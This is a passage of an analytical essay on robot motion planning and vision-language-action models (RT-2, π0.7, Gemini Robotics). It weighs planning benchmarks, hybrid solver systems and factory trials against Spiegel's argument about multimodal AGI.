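Take a flat arm with two one-metre links and its shoulder at (0, 0). If $\theta_1$ is the angle of the shoulder and $\theta_2$ the bend at the elbow, the hand is at

$$x=\cos\theta_1+\cos(\theta_1+\theta_2),\qquad y=\sin\theta_1+\sin(\theta_1+\theta_2).$$

Suppose the hand must reach (1, 1). Squaring and adding the two equations gives $x^2+y^2=2+2\cos\theta_2$. The left side is 2, so $\cos\theta_2=0$ and the elbow must bend 90° one way or the other. The joint angles (0°, 90°) work, with the elbow at (1, 0), and so do (90°, −90°), with the elbow at (0, 1). If there is an obstacle at (1, 0), only (90°, −90°) works.

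The instruction "reach (1, 1)" therefore does not determine the movement. Choosing the right movement requires knowing where the obstacle is, and no skill with language can replace that knowledge.

Averaging the two solutions gives (45°, 0°), a straight arm with its hand at about (1.41, 1.41), which misses the target by 59 centimetres. A policy can make exactly this mistake. If half of the demonstrations use joint angles $a_1$ and half use $a_2$, and training minimizes the squared error, the best single prediction $a$ minimizes

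$$\tfrac12\lVert a-a_1\rVert^2+\tfrac12\lVert a-a_2\rVert^2,$$

and the answer is $a=(a_1+a_2)/2$. Every demonstration succeeded, yet the policy that fits them best fails. Predicting hand positions would avoid the problem here, since both demonstrations end at (1, 1), but not in general. If half the demonstrators pass a vase on the left and half on the right, the average path goes through the vase.

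A motion task can have many solutions, just as an image can have many captions. In both cases, a generative model that learns the distribution of examples can pick one answer instead of blending several. Many current policies learn from demonstrations this way and produce movement without an explicit planner.

The obstacle also restricts how the arm gets to the target. When the shoulder is at 0°, the elbow is at (1, 0) however far it bends, so one small object in the room becomes a wall across the whole configuration space. Suppose the arm starts straight, at (−30°, 0°). The direct route to (90°, −90°) turns the shoulder through 0° and hits the obstacle. If the shoulder can turn fully around, the arm can go the other way, through 180°, and then bend its elbow. The shoulder then turns 240° instead of 120°, and the hand at first moves away from its target.

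### Searching for a path

A computer could check every configuration of a robot with two joints, but seven joints that each turn full circle have $72^7$ configurations, or about ten trillion, even in steps of 5°. Motion planning is also PSPACE-hard, as Garrett and colleagues note, so no known algorithm is fast in every case. Most practical planners either sample configurations at random or improve a rough path by optimization.

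The best-known sampling method is the rapidly-exploring random tree (RRT), which Steven LaValle introduced in 1998. It works as follows.

1. Start a tree that contains only the initial configuration.
2. Pick a random configuration, or occasionally the goal.
3. Find the configuration in the tree that is nearest to it.
4. Take a short step, say 5°, from there towards the random configuration.
5. Check the step for collisions. If it is clear, add the new configuration to the tree and record which one it came from. Otherwise discard it.
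6. Repeat until the tree comes close enough to the goal to connect, then follow the records back to the start.

For the two-joint arm, the planner discards every step that crosses the wall at 0°. Random picks elsewhere extend the tree in the other direction until a branch passes 180° and reaches the goal. The tree spreads quickly because a random pick is more likely to land in a large unexplored region, and the planner then extends the branch nearest to that region.

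Under some conditions, the chance that such a planner misses an existing path approaches zero as it runs longer. If no path exists, though, it searches forever. The paths it finds also tend to be jagged.

Trajectory optimization starts with a complete path $q_1,\dots,q_T$, which may pass through obstacles, and adjusts it to reduce a cost. A simple version is

$$J=\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\lVert q_{t+1}-q_t\rVert^2+w\sum_{t=1}^{T}c(q_t),$$

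where $c(q)$ is large when the robot is touching or close to an obstacle and $w$ sets how much that counts. The first sum favours short, even movements and the second pushes the path away from objects. This often gives smooth results quickly, but it can get stuck. In the example, small adjustments to the direct route will never get it past the wall, because the wall covers every elbow angle. Developers therefore try several starting paths, or use one from a sampling planner.

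### When the geometry changes the plan

A robot doing a household task must move objects as well as itself. To grasp an object in a particular way, the gripper must match six numbers, three for position and three for orientation. This leaves an arm with seven joints only one degree of freedom, and a randomly chosen configuration has no chance of matching all six numbers exactly. Planners therefore use inverse kinematics to find configurations that match directly.

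The harder problem is that the list of steps and the geometry depend on each other. Garrett and colleagues give the example of a robot that has to put a pot on a burner. The obvious plan is to go to the pot, pick it up, carry it to the burner and put it down. This is a plan skeleton, with the grasp, the final position and the paths still to be chosen. If a kettle is on the burner, no choice of grasp, position and paths works, and the robot needs a skeleton that first moves the kettle. The new steps change the geometry, since the kettle becomes an obstacle somewhere else.

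Task and motion planning means searching for steps and movements together. A system that writes its whole plan in words before checking any geometry will fail when cooking, unless it can revise the steps after a check fails.

Garrett and colleagues restrict most of their survey to rigid objects of known shape, in a fully known world where every action has a predictable result. Kitchens rarely meet these conditions. A grip holds only while the sideways force is small enough,

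$$|f_t|\le\mu f_n,$$

where $f_n$ is the force pressing the surfaces together and $\mu$ depends on the materials. A wet plate has a lower $\mu$ than a dry one, and a photograph may not show the difference. Each point of contact can also be apart, sticking or sliding. Ten contacts allow up to $3^{10}=59{,}049$ combinations, and each has its own equations of motion.

Soft objects are harder to plan for than rigid ones. Six numbers fix the position and orientation of a rigid cup, but a towel or a rope can take a vast number of shapes, and the robot directly controls only the parts it is holding. Untying a knot, one of Spiegel's examples, combines friction, changing contacts and a soft object, so a planner that can steer an arm around a shelf can't necessarily do it.

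### Plans made of symbols

Most tests of planning in language models leave out geometry. They use problems that researchers can write in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), which describes objects and the conditions and effects of each action. In Blocksworld, for instance, the task is to rearrange stacks by moving one block at a time.

PlanBench, a set of such problems, became well known because early language models did badly on it. In *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), GPT-5.4 still solved only 7 to 49 per cent of the problems on its own, depending on the task. When it translated them into PDDL for a conventional planner, it solved 90 to 100 per cent. Gemini 3 Flash scored about 97 per cent or more on every task without the planner, and adding the planner barely changed its scores.

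The GPT-5.4 figures are questionable. The smaller GPT-5-mini averaged 77 per cent on its own in the same tests, against 28 per cent for GPT-5.4. Another language model graded the answers by comparing them with reference plans, and La Malfa and colleagues warn that this kind of grading is brittle.

Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, used a program to verify every plan and gave the models no tools. They also set much harder problems. Their Blocksworld tasks had up to 477 blocks and plans of more than 1,000 steps, compared with at most five blocks and 16 steps in PlanBench. They created 360 new problems of eight kinds, then repeated the test with random strings in place of meaningful names. Changing the names does not affect Scorpion Maidu, the strongest conventional planner in the comparison.

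| System | Solved with ordinary names | Solved with random names |
|---|---|---|
| Scorpion Maidu | 234 | 234 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |

Gemini still recognized four of the eight kinds of problem from their structure, so memory of similar puzzles may have helped it. But it did almost as well as before on the other four. The blanket claim that language models cannot plan is out of date, at least for plans made of symbols. Conventional planners still need far less computation, often only seconds on a single processor core, and they did better on some kinds of problem. In Sokoban, which involves pushing boxes around a grid, Gemini solved 15 of 45 problems and the best planner solved 22.

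These results address only part of Spiegel's claim. In PDDL, putting a pot on a burner is a single step that succeeds if its listed conditions hold. A person has already decided that the kettle matters and included it in the problem description.

### Judging paths and positions

Wu, Zhang and Brandão (2026) came closer to testing geometry in *Evaluating VLMs' Spatial Reasoning Over Robot Motion*. They generated different routes through simulated homes with sampling planners, including a version of RRT that grows one tree from the start and another from the goal. They drew the routes as coloured dots on a picture and asked VLMs which route matched a request, such as staying away from a lamp. Qwen2.5-VL did best overall, choosing correctly on 71.4 per cent of 126 navigation problems and 65.5 per cent of 432 problems involving a robot arm.

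A common mistake was failing to identify the shortest or longest route, a comparison that is trivial for a planner. Sometimes the models chose a colour that was not in the picture. Qwen2.5-VL and GPT-4o, the two main models tested, are old by now, so their scores are weak evidence about the systems of late 2026. The models also only had to choose among finished routes, which is easier than finding one.

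A planner more directly needs an object's position in three dimensions, and *Embo-Harness* (Wu, Liao and colleagues, 2026) tested how accurately GPT-6 Astra estimates it. At the model's highest reasoning setting and with the sharpest images tested, its estimates were off by 9.1 centimetres on average, and only 28 per cent were within 5 centimetres. Blurrier images raised the average error to 14.1 centimetres and lowered success on 20 simulated tasks from 83.3 to 65 per cent. An error of 9 centimetres is more than the width of most cups. A planner that relies on such an estimate cannot correct it and would plan a path to the wrong place.

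### Letting a solver find the motion

In hybrid systems, a language model or VLM interprets the instruction and a conventional solver finds the movement. In VoxPoser (2023), a language model wrote code that marked regions of a three-dimensional map as desirable or undesirable, and a planner then found a path for the hand. ReKep (2024) used points on objects, such as the tip of a teapot's spout and the centre of a cup. A VLM wrote short functions that measured how far the points were from a required arrangement, and an optimizer looked for hand positions that would bring them into it.

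*TiPToP* (Shen, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) is a recent system that includes full task and motion planning. It estimates depth from a pair of images taken by a camera on the robot's wrist, and separate networks outline the objects and suggest grasps. A VLM turns the instruction into a symbolic goal. For "serve peanut butter crackers on each tray", the VLM identified two packets among similar snacks and specified that each should be on a different tray. The planner then tried several sequences of steps, including some that first moved a drinks can out of the way, and searched for grasps, positions and collision-free paths that made one of them work.

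TiPToP uses no robot training data. On real arms and in simulation, it had a higher average success rate than π0.5-DROID, a VLA that its developers fine-tuned on 350 hours of demonstrations, and it finished faster on average. An outside team ran one of the two real setups. But TiPToP observes the scene only once, before it carries out the plan. Most of its failures came from unstable grasps, as one would expect when a robot cannot detect that an object is slipping.

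Other hybrids let the model respond to failure. *CodeActionBench* (2026) gives a model tools that plan a path to any hand position the model specifies and reject the command if they find none. A system needs rejections like this to revise its steps at the stove. In *Make Code as Policy Great Again* (2026), the model writes programs for complete movements and chooses the next one after observing the result. *M³P-R1* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to train a language model to write optimization problems for a solver.

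In these systems, the model's share of the skill depends on what its tools already do. In *CaP-X* (2026), success rates across 12 models fell as the researchers removed ready-made control functions.

### Networks that learn to plan motion

A network can also learn to plan paths itself. *PerFACT* (2025) generates scenes and planning problems automatically, and any conventional planner can solve them to produce training examples. *Muninn* (2026) includes a test of diffusion models that turn random noise into a complete path for a seven-joint arm. The test uses only problems that a straight line through configuration space would not solve and for which a two-tree RRT planner found at least one solution. An ordinary collision checker then examines every point on the network's path.

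These diffusion models are generative and produce motion plans, so generative training does not rule out motion planning. However, they have been tested only in simulated scenes with fixed obstacles, and conventional software both supplies the training examples and checks the plans.

The supply of examples matters more for the argument about scaling. When the shapes are known, a computer can generate and solve as many planning problems as it has time for, much as a Go program can play games against itself. The shortage of physical data that Spiegel describes therefore hardly affects this kind of planning. It is a problem for tasks such as handling towels and wet plates, because no comparably reliable planner exists to produce the examples.

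### Whether calling a planner counts

In The Gradient, Spiegel says the multimodal approach will not lead to an AGI that can perform motion planning. If that claim is about what a finished system can do, TiPToP is a counterexample within its range of tasks, because it takes images and an instruction and returns a collision-free movement.

Spiegel could object that people wrote the kinematics, the collision checks and the search, so TiPToP's success doesn't show that a generative model learned any of them. He also doubts whether producing text and planning motion should be separate capabilities, and a hybrid separates them completely. But he names task and motion planning as a field that makes good use of world models in his sense, and he advises people who keep modalities separate to draw on classical fields when joining them. A VLM that sets goals for a planner follows this advice.

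*An Unexpected Robot Policy* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on the 42 simulated tasks of the RoboDojo benchmark. The models chose hand positions, and ordinary software worked out the joint movements. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 22.48 per cent of trials, more than any of the 40 trained policies on the public leaderboard. GPT-5.5 succeeded in 0.88 per cent with the same software. The software alone therefore cannot explain Astra's result, since using a better general model made the success rate about 25 times higher.

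Embo-Harness tested Astra on 20 tasks with and without inverse kinematics software. Astra succeeded in 43.3 per cent of trials when it could use the software, and in 20 per cent when it had to write the joint angles directly. It has some ability to control joints, but it is much better at specifying where the hand should go.

*BiGym 2.0* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a case between using a tool and doing without one. Models wrote programs to control a simulated humanoid. A ready-made controller handled walking and balance, but the models received no kinematics tools and had to work out for themselves how to move the arms, so it is difficult to call this evasion. Programs by GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 did better than every trained policy at reaching for two targets at once, one with each hand, but they seldom succeeded at moving plates. A fine-tuned VLA had the best average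 over the nine tasks.

In the RoboDojo tests, the software did not guarantee a collision-free path, and Astra once knocked over a tower while reaching for the next block. It completed the tower in 2 per cent of trials, compared with 78.7 per cent for the best trained policy, and succeeded in only 4 per cent on the tasks that demanded precision. The pattern was similar in the real-robot trials of Embo-Harness. Astra stacked blocks and packed fruit in all ten attempts, but it washed dishes in only two of five, where it had to locate a small tap switch, and put flowers in a vase in three of five.

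Speed is another limit. *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (Galbot Team, 2026) reports that 30 seconds of simulated walking took 250 calls to the model, averaging about 40 seconds each. The simulation was paused during these calls, for nearly three hours in total, but a real robot that is losing its balance cannot pause while the model responds.

Motion planning in the narrow sense is therefore a poor example of what multimodal systems will lack. They can use planning software that has existed for decades and works well when the geometry it is given is correct. The claim is stronger for the information a planner is given, such as where things are, how they will respond to a push and which actions are available. In TiPToP, people still define those actions. Its developers had to add a new symbol, a new action and a controller before it could wipe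 a whiteboard. To untie a knot, it would need someone to define loops and pulls in the same way, and a model of how the rope moves when the gripper pulls it.

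## How vision-language-action models produce movement

A vision-language-action model learns its movements from recordings, mostly of people operating robots by remote control, so unlike TiPToP it does not need anyone to define its actions. The simplest of these models also move without searching for a path or checking for collisions, and nothing guarantees that their movements are possible or safe. How far these models can go beyond the recordings depends partly on how developers connect language to movement, and Spiegel expects that connection to fail.

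### Movements written as text

In March 2023 Google announced PaLM-E, a 12-billion-parameter vision-language model that produced short commands in English, such as "move the blue block to the left". PaLM-E was too large to run on the robot, according to the newsletter Understanding AI, so it ran in a data centre. A smaller model on the robot turned its commands into motion and had to fill in any details they left out, such as where to grip the block.

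Google's RT-2, announced that July, removed the smaller model. Its developers trained PaLM-E to produce the robot's actions directly, as strings of eight numbers such as "1 128 91 241 5 101 127 217". The first number determined whether the robot continued or stopped. The next three set the gripper's position, three more set its angle, and the last set how far it opened. Each number was a token in the same vocabulary as words, so the network predicted a movement the same way it predicted the rest of a sentence. After each action, it received a new camera image and produced eight more numbers.

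Gato had also written motor commands as tokens, but RT-2 started from a network that had already learned from text and images on the web. Researchers tested whether that knowledge would transfer to controlling the arm by putting a can of Coca-Cola on a counter with photographs of Snoop Dogg, Tom Cruise and Taylor Swift. They told the robot to move the can to Taylor Swift, who did not appear in the robot data. It picked up the can and moved it towards her picture.

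This is evidence against a strong form of premise 4. The system matched a name learned from text to a face in an image and used the match to determine where a movement should end, even though Google had trained parts of the system separately. But the movement was ordinary. People had already operated Google's robots through more than 130,000 tasks, many of which involved picking things up and moving them. The RT-2 paper acknowledges that web data gave the robot no new motions, only new ways to choose among those it had practised.

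Karol Hausman, a member of the team, told Understanding AI that the test caused "huge, huge excitement", but later in the same interview he called the demonstration "totally unimpressive". In another trial, the gripper lurched back and forth with a strawberry for several seconds before barely getting it into the right bowl. One cause was that RT-2 produced commands too slowly. A robot ideally receives about 50 commands per second, but the smallest version of RT-2, with 5 billion parameters, produced about five, and larger versions were slower.

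### Generating a second of movement at once

Most later models produce an action chunk, a sequence of future commands generated together. For a robot with two arms, each with six joints and a gripper, one command contains 14 numbers and a chunk of 50 commands contains 700. RT-2's smallest version produced about 40 numbers per second, one after another. At that rate, a chunk would take more than 17 seconds.

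Flow matching produces all 700 numbers in parallel. Tong and colleagues used essentially the same method for images, but here the output is a list of motor commands. The network receives the camera images, the instruction, and a mixture of noise and a demonstrated chunk, and it learns the direction from the noise to the chunk.

Flow matching is usually trained with squared error. The same error makes a simple policy average two valid movements, such as passing a vase on the left or on the right, and drive the arm into the vase. Flow matching avoids this because the network receives a mixture of noise and a demonstrated movement and averages only over the demonstrations that could have produced that mixture, which become fewer as the noise decreases.

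A one-number example shows the effect. Let −1 mean passing the vase on the left and +1 passing it on the right, with half the demonstrations on each side. If the noise follows a standard normal distribution, and $\tau$ is the demonstration's share of the mixture (0 for pure noise, 1 for the demonstrated movement), the best possible prediction for a mixture with value $x$ is

$$v(x,\tau)=\frac{\tanh\!\left(\dfrac{\tau x}{(1-\tau)^2}\right)-x}{1-\tau}.$$

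The tanh term is the average of the demonstrations that fit $x$. At $\tau=0$ it is zero, because pure noise gives no information about the side, so the first step moves towards the middle. As $\tau$ increases, the term moves quickly towards −1 or +1. The starting noise determines which side the model ends on. Five equal steps in $\tau$ take a starting value of 0.5 to 0.40, 0.33, 0.34, 0.60 and 1.00, and a starting value of −0.5 ends at −1.00.

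With only five steps, the roughly 4 per cent of noise draws that start within about 0.045 of zero end short of 0.9 on either side, and a few of those movements would hit the vase. More steps reduce the problem but take longer.

RT-2 could also avoid averaging by giving the tokens for "left" and "right" a probability of one half each and then picking one. So the main advantage of flow matching over tokens is that it is fast and does not round the commands. A policy that chose a side again at every command could start left and then swerve right. Chunks help prevent this because the commands in a chunk belong to one movement.

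### The parts of π0.7

Hausman left Google and co-founded Physical Intelligence with four other members of the RT-2 team and two people from outside Google. In April 2026, Physical Intelligence presented a model that combines these methods with several others. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a VLA with about 5 billion parameters and two further networks that guide it.

The largest part of the VLA is a 4-billion-parameter VLM, which starts from Google's Gemma 3. It processes a text prompt, the robot's joint positions, and images from up to four cameras, plus up to six earlier frames from each. The action expert, an 860-million-parameter transformer, uses the VLM's internal activations to produce 50 commands at a time through five steps of flow matching.

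π0.7's training limits how the two parts learn from each other. A network normally learns by passing its error backwards as gradients, which indicate how each parameter should change. In π0.7, gradients from the action expert do not enter the VLM, so errors in the expert's movements change only the expert. Physical Intelligence had reported in 2025 that simply attaching such an expert slowed training and damaged the transfer of knowledge from the VLM. The VLM still learns about movement because it is also trained to predict the same actions as tokens. π0.7 therefore still uses RT-2's method in training, although the robot uses the action expert's output.

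The first guiding network is a high-level policy that turns "clean the kitchen" into smaller instructions, such as "open the fridge door". It has the same architecture as the VLA, and a person can give the instructions instead. PaLM-E similarly gave instructions to a smaller network, but here the network receiving them is a VLM that was itself trained on web data.

The instruction "Open the fridge door" does not specify how to grasp the handle. The other guiding network supplies some of that detail by generating subgoals, which are images of how the scene should look from each camera a few seconds later. The network is based on BAGEL, ByteDance's 14-billion-parameter image model. Ai and colleagues call the network a lightweight world model, but it receives an instruction, not motor commands, so it shows what success should look like rather than predicting what a particular movement would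 do.

A subgoal image makes the VLA's problem easier, because it only has to find the movement that leads from the current image to the subgoal. The VLA learned so much faster with subgoals that the team included them in only a quarter of the training examples, to let it work without them too. Some subgoals were real later frames and others came from the image generator, which gave the VLA practice with imperfect images.

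### Learning from bad demonstrations

π0.7's training data includes failed attempts, clumsy demonstrations and recordings of earlier models at work. Flow matching alone does not make such data useful. A model that reproduces the whole range of its examples will also reproduce the bad ones, and Ai and colleagues warn that in practice training can still blend different strategies.

They therefore label each recording with its length, a quality score from 1 to 5, and whether the robot made a mistake in that part. When the robot works, the prompt asks for quality 5, no mistakes, and a speed near the fastest recordings of that task. The developers can also exaggerate the effect of the labels. If $v_c$ is the predicted direction with the labels and $v_u$ the direction without them, the model follows

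$$v_c+\beta\,(v_c-v_u),$$

with $\beta$ between 1.3 and 2.2. If the labels raise one number from 0.8 to 1.0, a $\beta$ of 1.7 raises it to 1.34.

To test the labels, the team trained eight models to fold T-shirts and shorts, using the best 30, 50, 80 or 100 per cent of the recordings, each with and without labels. The models trained with labels kept improving as the dataset grew, even though the average quality of the recordings fell, while adding poorer recordings could make the models trained without labels worse. For robots, at least, more data reliably helps only if the model can distinguish good examples from bad ones.

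### One control cycle

Most of Physical Intelligence's robots execute 50 commands per second, so a chunk of 50 covers one second. The robot carries out only the first 15 or 25 (0.3 or 0.5 seconds) before the model starts generating a new chunk from fresh images.

The calculation takes between 38 and 127 milliseconds, depending on how many images the model uses. Meanwhile, the arm keeps executing the old chunk, completing six or seven more commands at the longest delay. A new chunk computed without those commands could begin with a jerk, so the model receives them as input and continues from them. In training, the team simulated delays of up to 12 commands, or 240 milliseconds.

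The subgoal images change more slowly. Generating a new set takes 1.25 seconds, even on four high-end graphics processors. The system requests a new set when the instruction changes or four seconds have passed. Until the new images arrive, the VLA keeps working towards the old ones.

This is a simple form of sensorimotor reasoning in Spiegel's sense, since each movement changes the images that determine the next one. It is far faster than GPT-6 Astra was in the Galbot Team's walking test, but it still leaves gaps between observations. If a cup starts to slip just after the cameras record a frame, a robot executing 25 commands per chunk can take more than 0.6 seconds to correct for it.

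### Tasks the model had practised

Ai and colleagues first tested π0.7 on difficult tasks that were in its training data, including making espresso, assembling boxes and folding laundry. Physical Intelligence already had a separate model for each task, improved by reinforcement learning. The single π0.7 model performed about as well as these specialists, and it folded more laundry and assembled more boxes per hour.

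This is a stronger result than Gato's, because Gato usually performed well below the experts it learned from. But π0.7's training data also included recordings of the specialists, and a version trained without any recordings of robots working autonomously did worse. The test shows that one network can perform many physical skills at a high level, but not that it could have reached that level without the specialists.

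The team then tested the model in four kitchens and two bedrooms that were not in its training data, giving it sequences of three to six instructions. It followed many more of the instructions than the company's earlier models did. It also did better with unusually worded requests, such as to pick up the object one would use to eat soup.

The more revealing tests went against habits in the data. In the recordings, people put rubbish in the bin and dishes in a tub, and the researchers asked the robot to do the opposite. They also asked it to move food from the microwave to the fridge, although the data only showed food going from the fridge to the microwave. A model that had merely memorized what people do would not follow these instructions. π0.7 did much better than its predecessors at both tasks, but the generated subgoals were critical to its success on the microwave task.

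Both sides can cite that last result. The VLA had evidently not linked the words "from the microwave to the fridge" firmly enough to the movements, which is the kind of mismatch between text and action that Spiegel predicts. But the remedy was another separately trained network, BAGEL. It had learned from enough pictures to draw food in a fridge, and the VLA could act on the drawing.

### A shirt and an unfamiliar arm

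In one test, π0.7 folded a T-shirt with a pair of UR5e industrial arms, although all of the company's own laundry data came from other robots, mostly a pair of much lighter arms. The UR5e arms are longer and stand at the sides of the table, so copying the old movements would not work well. People operating the lighter robot often tilted the gripper to press the cloth against the table. On the UR5e, the model grasped the cloth from directly above, which suits those arms better.

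For comparison, the team recruited ten of its most experienced operators, who averaged 375 hours of remote-control experience. None had folded a shirt with the UR5e before, and they could not practise first.

| | Average progress on the task | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| π0.7 with generated subgoals | 85.6% | 80% |
| Ten expert operators | 90.9% | 80.6% |

Progress is scored out of six, with three points for completing the folds and three for neatness. Only a full score counts as success. The shirt started flat on the table. Each operator made three attempts, 30 in all, although no whole number of successes out of 30 gives exactly 80.6 per cent. Ai and colleagues do not say how many attempts the model made, so the near-tie could be partly luck.

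The people in the comparison were also at a disadvantage, because they were operating an unfamiliar machine by remote control. Almost any of them could have folded the shirt by hand. The test is better evidence than Gato's block stacking that skill can transfer between robots, because the arm changed and the cloth was soft, but it does not show that the model folds laundry as well as a person.

The model also attempted tasks for which nobody had collected data. It could do some short ones when asked, such as pressing the plunger of a coffee maker or scooping rice into a cooker. It could not do longer ones, such as cooking a sweet potato in an air fryer, from a single request. A person had to coach the robot through the steps with instructions like "open the air fryer", but did not have to demonstrate the movements. The team then trained the high-level policy on the coaching, after which the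 robot did about as well without the person.

Ai and colleagues say that success rates often exceed 90 per cent on tasks in the training data, but fall to 60 to 80 per cent on new tasks or new combinations of task and robot. At an 80 per cent success rate, a robot would complete a chore made of three such tasks about half the time, if the failures were independent and it could not recover from them.

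The team also cautions that it cannot be sure the "unseen" tasks are absent from the dataset, which is very large and varied. A similar skill may appear under another label or as an incidental part of another task, and similar kitchen appliances do appear in some of the videos of people and in outside datasets. The team suspects that the model mostly remixes what it has learned, and argues that this is what generalizing by combination means. Whether the model is remixing or learning something new hardly matters to someone who wants a robot to load an air fryer, but it matters more for a forecast, because remixing works only while the data contains the necessary pieces. When the team removed the most varied 20 per cent of the robot data, performance on new tasks fell much further than when it removed a random 20 per cent.

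### Gemini Robotics

Google DeepMind has also moved away from RT-2's single stream of tokens. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that its Gemini Robotics 1.5 system could transfer motions learned on one robot to another without a specialized model for each body. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes the version the company announced on 30 July 2026, in which a reasoning model observes the room, plans the steps and checks their progress, while a VLA produces the movements. Google DeepMind's product page, *Gemini Robotics 2*, states that each model has "a specialist role" but that they operate as one system.

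The reasoning model has to detect when one step has finished so that it can start the next. Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* reports 91.3 per cent accuracy on a test of finding the moment when something happens, with an average error of 0.96 seconds. That error is small enough for noticing that a drawer is open but too large for catching a falling glass, so the VLA has to handle fast corrections.

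The new VLA could control a whole humanoid, whereas earlier versions had controlled only the upper body for work at a table. Asked to put a watering can in a bin on a low shelf, Apptronik's Apollo 2 robot walked to a table, picked up the can, stepped over to the shelves and put it in place. Parada acknowledges that the robots still need to move faster. She also reports that a smaller version of the model can adapt to a new two-armed robot with a few hours of data, typically fewer than 200 examples, which is quick but not zero-shot.

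The demonstrations look better than the success rates. Humanoid Guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* lists the company's own figures:

| Hardware | Task | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Five-fingered hand | Unscrewing a light bulb | 92% |
| Five-fingered hand | Tying a rubbish bag | 44% |
| Five-fingered hand | Sealing a ziplock bag | 40% |
| Five-fingered hand | Screwing in a light bulb | 36% |
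| Five-fingered hand | Using a dustpan | 32% |
| Whole humanoid | Picking up from a shelf | 76.3% |
| Whole humanoid | Picking up from a table | 68.4% |
| Whole humanoid | Picking up from the floor | 45.7% |
| Two arms with simple grippers | Precise insertion | 89.6% |
| Two arms with simple grippers | General picking and placing | 74.2% |

A robot that can unscrew a bulb 92 per cent of the time clearly has some working concept of bulbs and sockets. Screwing one in also requires lining up the thread and feeling whether it has caught, which may explain much of the robot's lower success rate at that task. If incoherent concepts were the main problem, the robot would probably fail at the two tasks at more similar rates.

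Gemini Robotics 2.5 followed on 10 November 2026. Infobae's *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz* (2026) reports that DeepMind tested it on more than 200 tasks, including serving food with tongs, tying a bow on a gift box and moving liquid with a pipette. Success rates were 30 to 100 per cent higher than the previous version's, depending on the task, and the robots worked 20 to 30 per cent faster. If these are relative increases, as the wording suggests, even the largest would raise the success rate on the dustpan task only from 32 to 64 per cent.

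In July, Parada had said the company was still working towards human-level dexterity. Google DeepMind's later product page, *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, claims that the new model "unlocks human-level dexterity" but gives no test results. Tying a bow is impressive for a robot, since ribbon is as hard to plan for as rope, but showing human-level skill requires a comparison with people and a success rate for each task.

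### Sorting parts at Mercedes-Benz

The factory trial is the best evidence so far that a VLA can do useful work outside a laboratory. Apollo 2 robots worked on active production lines at Mercedes-Benz plants in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany. They took metal brackets from bins of loose parts and arranged them on trays in the order each car needed. DeepMind reports a success rate of 96 per cent and calls the trial a pilot.

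Infobae's *Robots de Google hacen más de 200 tareas* (2026) says that the robots worked autonomously and could correct deviations without human help. But neither that article nor Infobae's other report gives the number of parts the robots handled or how often a person had to step in. UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils Gemini Robotics 2.5 for robots*, which relays an account by the technology site Ars Technica, also omits both figures.

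How to interpret the 96 per cent depends on those numbers. With 96 successes in 100 independent attempts, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 90 to 98 per cent, while with 960 in 1,000 it runs from about 95 to 97. It is also unclear whether a success is one part or a whole tray. If it is one part, and errors are independent and uncorrected, a tray of ten would be right only 66 per cent of the time. A robot that succeeds 96 per cent of the time because a technician intervenes every hour is also much less useful than one that runs overnight without help.

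The robots had also trained for this. Apptronik's chief executive, Jeff Cardenas, said the models improved greatly over a few weeks of more training, then lost very little performance when they moved to the factory. According to UA.News, Parada said developers must choose between the highest accuracy in particular situations and the ability to do a wide range of tasks. Kanishka Rao, a director at DeepMind, said closing the remaining 4 per cent would be difficult.

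The 96 per cent figure comes from a system specialized for one repetitive job, so it doesn't show that a robot could do all 200 listed tasks that reliably. π0.7 shows a similar trade-off between practised and new tasks. To meet Spiegel's definition of AGI, a single system would need to do a wide range of tasks reliably, and neither company has reported such a system.

### Which design the argument condemns

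π0.7 is a patchwork. Its VLM and its image generator come from different companies, with different training objectives, and its action expert has a third objective that the developers deliberately kept away from the VLM. Gemini Robotics also divides the work between specialized models. If premise 4 means that a system of this kind cannot transfer a physical skill to a new body or follow an instruction that contradicts its data, π0.7 is a counterexample.

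Spiegel objects to separate decoders because each may fill in a concept differently. This objection applies less clearly to RT-2, which produced words and movements through the same output and so was closer than π0.7 to the single action system he recommends. Developers then moved towards separate parts, mainly for speed, and movement improved. This is only weak evidence that separation does little harm, because the later models also had better data and three more years of development. A fair test would be to train two copies of one VLM on the same robot data, one with a shared output and one with separate outputs, and compare how well they act on unfamiliar instructions.

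Spiegel could answer that RT-2 was also a patchwork, because Google built it from a language model and an image encoder that had been trained separately. The objection would then be to where the parts came from, and it would count against both designs. But RT-2 needed that separate training to pass the Taylor Swift test, since it could not have learned from the robot data alone whose face to look for.

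He could also say that the real problem is learning from recordings, whatever the network's design. That objection would also apply to a unified network trained on demonstrations, so joining modalities would no longer be the problem. It would apply only partly to π0.7, which learned from recordings of specialist models that had improved through their own trial and error.

His near-term forecast holds up better than premise 4, because in November 2026 the best published robot models still fail at many things that a ten-year-old can do. Parada calls Gemini Robotics 2 a milestone towards "solving AGI in the physical world", but that phrase describes the company's goal, not a result. But when a robot unscrews a bulb and then cannot screw it back in, weak control of contact and a lack of suitable practice explain the failure better than a wrong account of how concepts fit together does. Developers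 can work on control and practice without giving up the patchwork.

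## How robot models perform when conditions change

A policy that does well under the conditions in its training recordings may have learned the task, or it may only have learned to repeat certain movements in a certain scene. Researchers can find out which by changing the camera angle, the position of an object or the wording of the instruction and measuring how often the policy still succeeds. Most of these studies test small models that anyone can download, such as OpenVLA, Nvidia's GR00T series, and Physical Intelligence's π0 and π0.5, the predecessors of π0.7. The simulation studies did not include π0.7 or Gemini Robotics 2.5, so they are weak evidence about the strongest systems.

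### Why a high score on LIBERO can mislead

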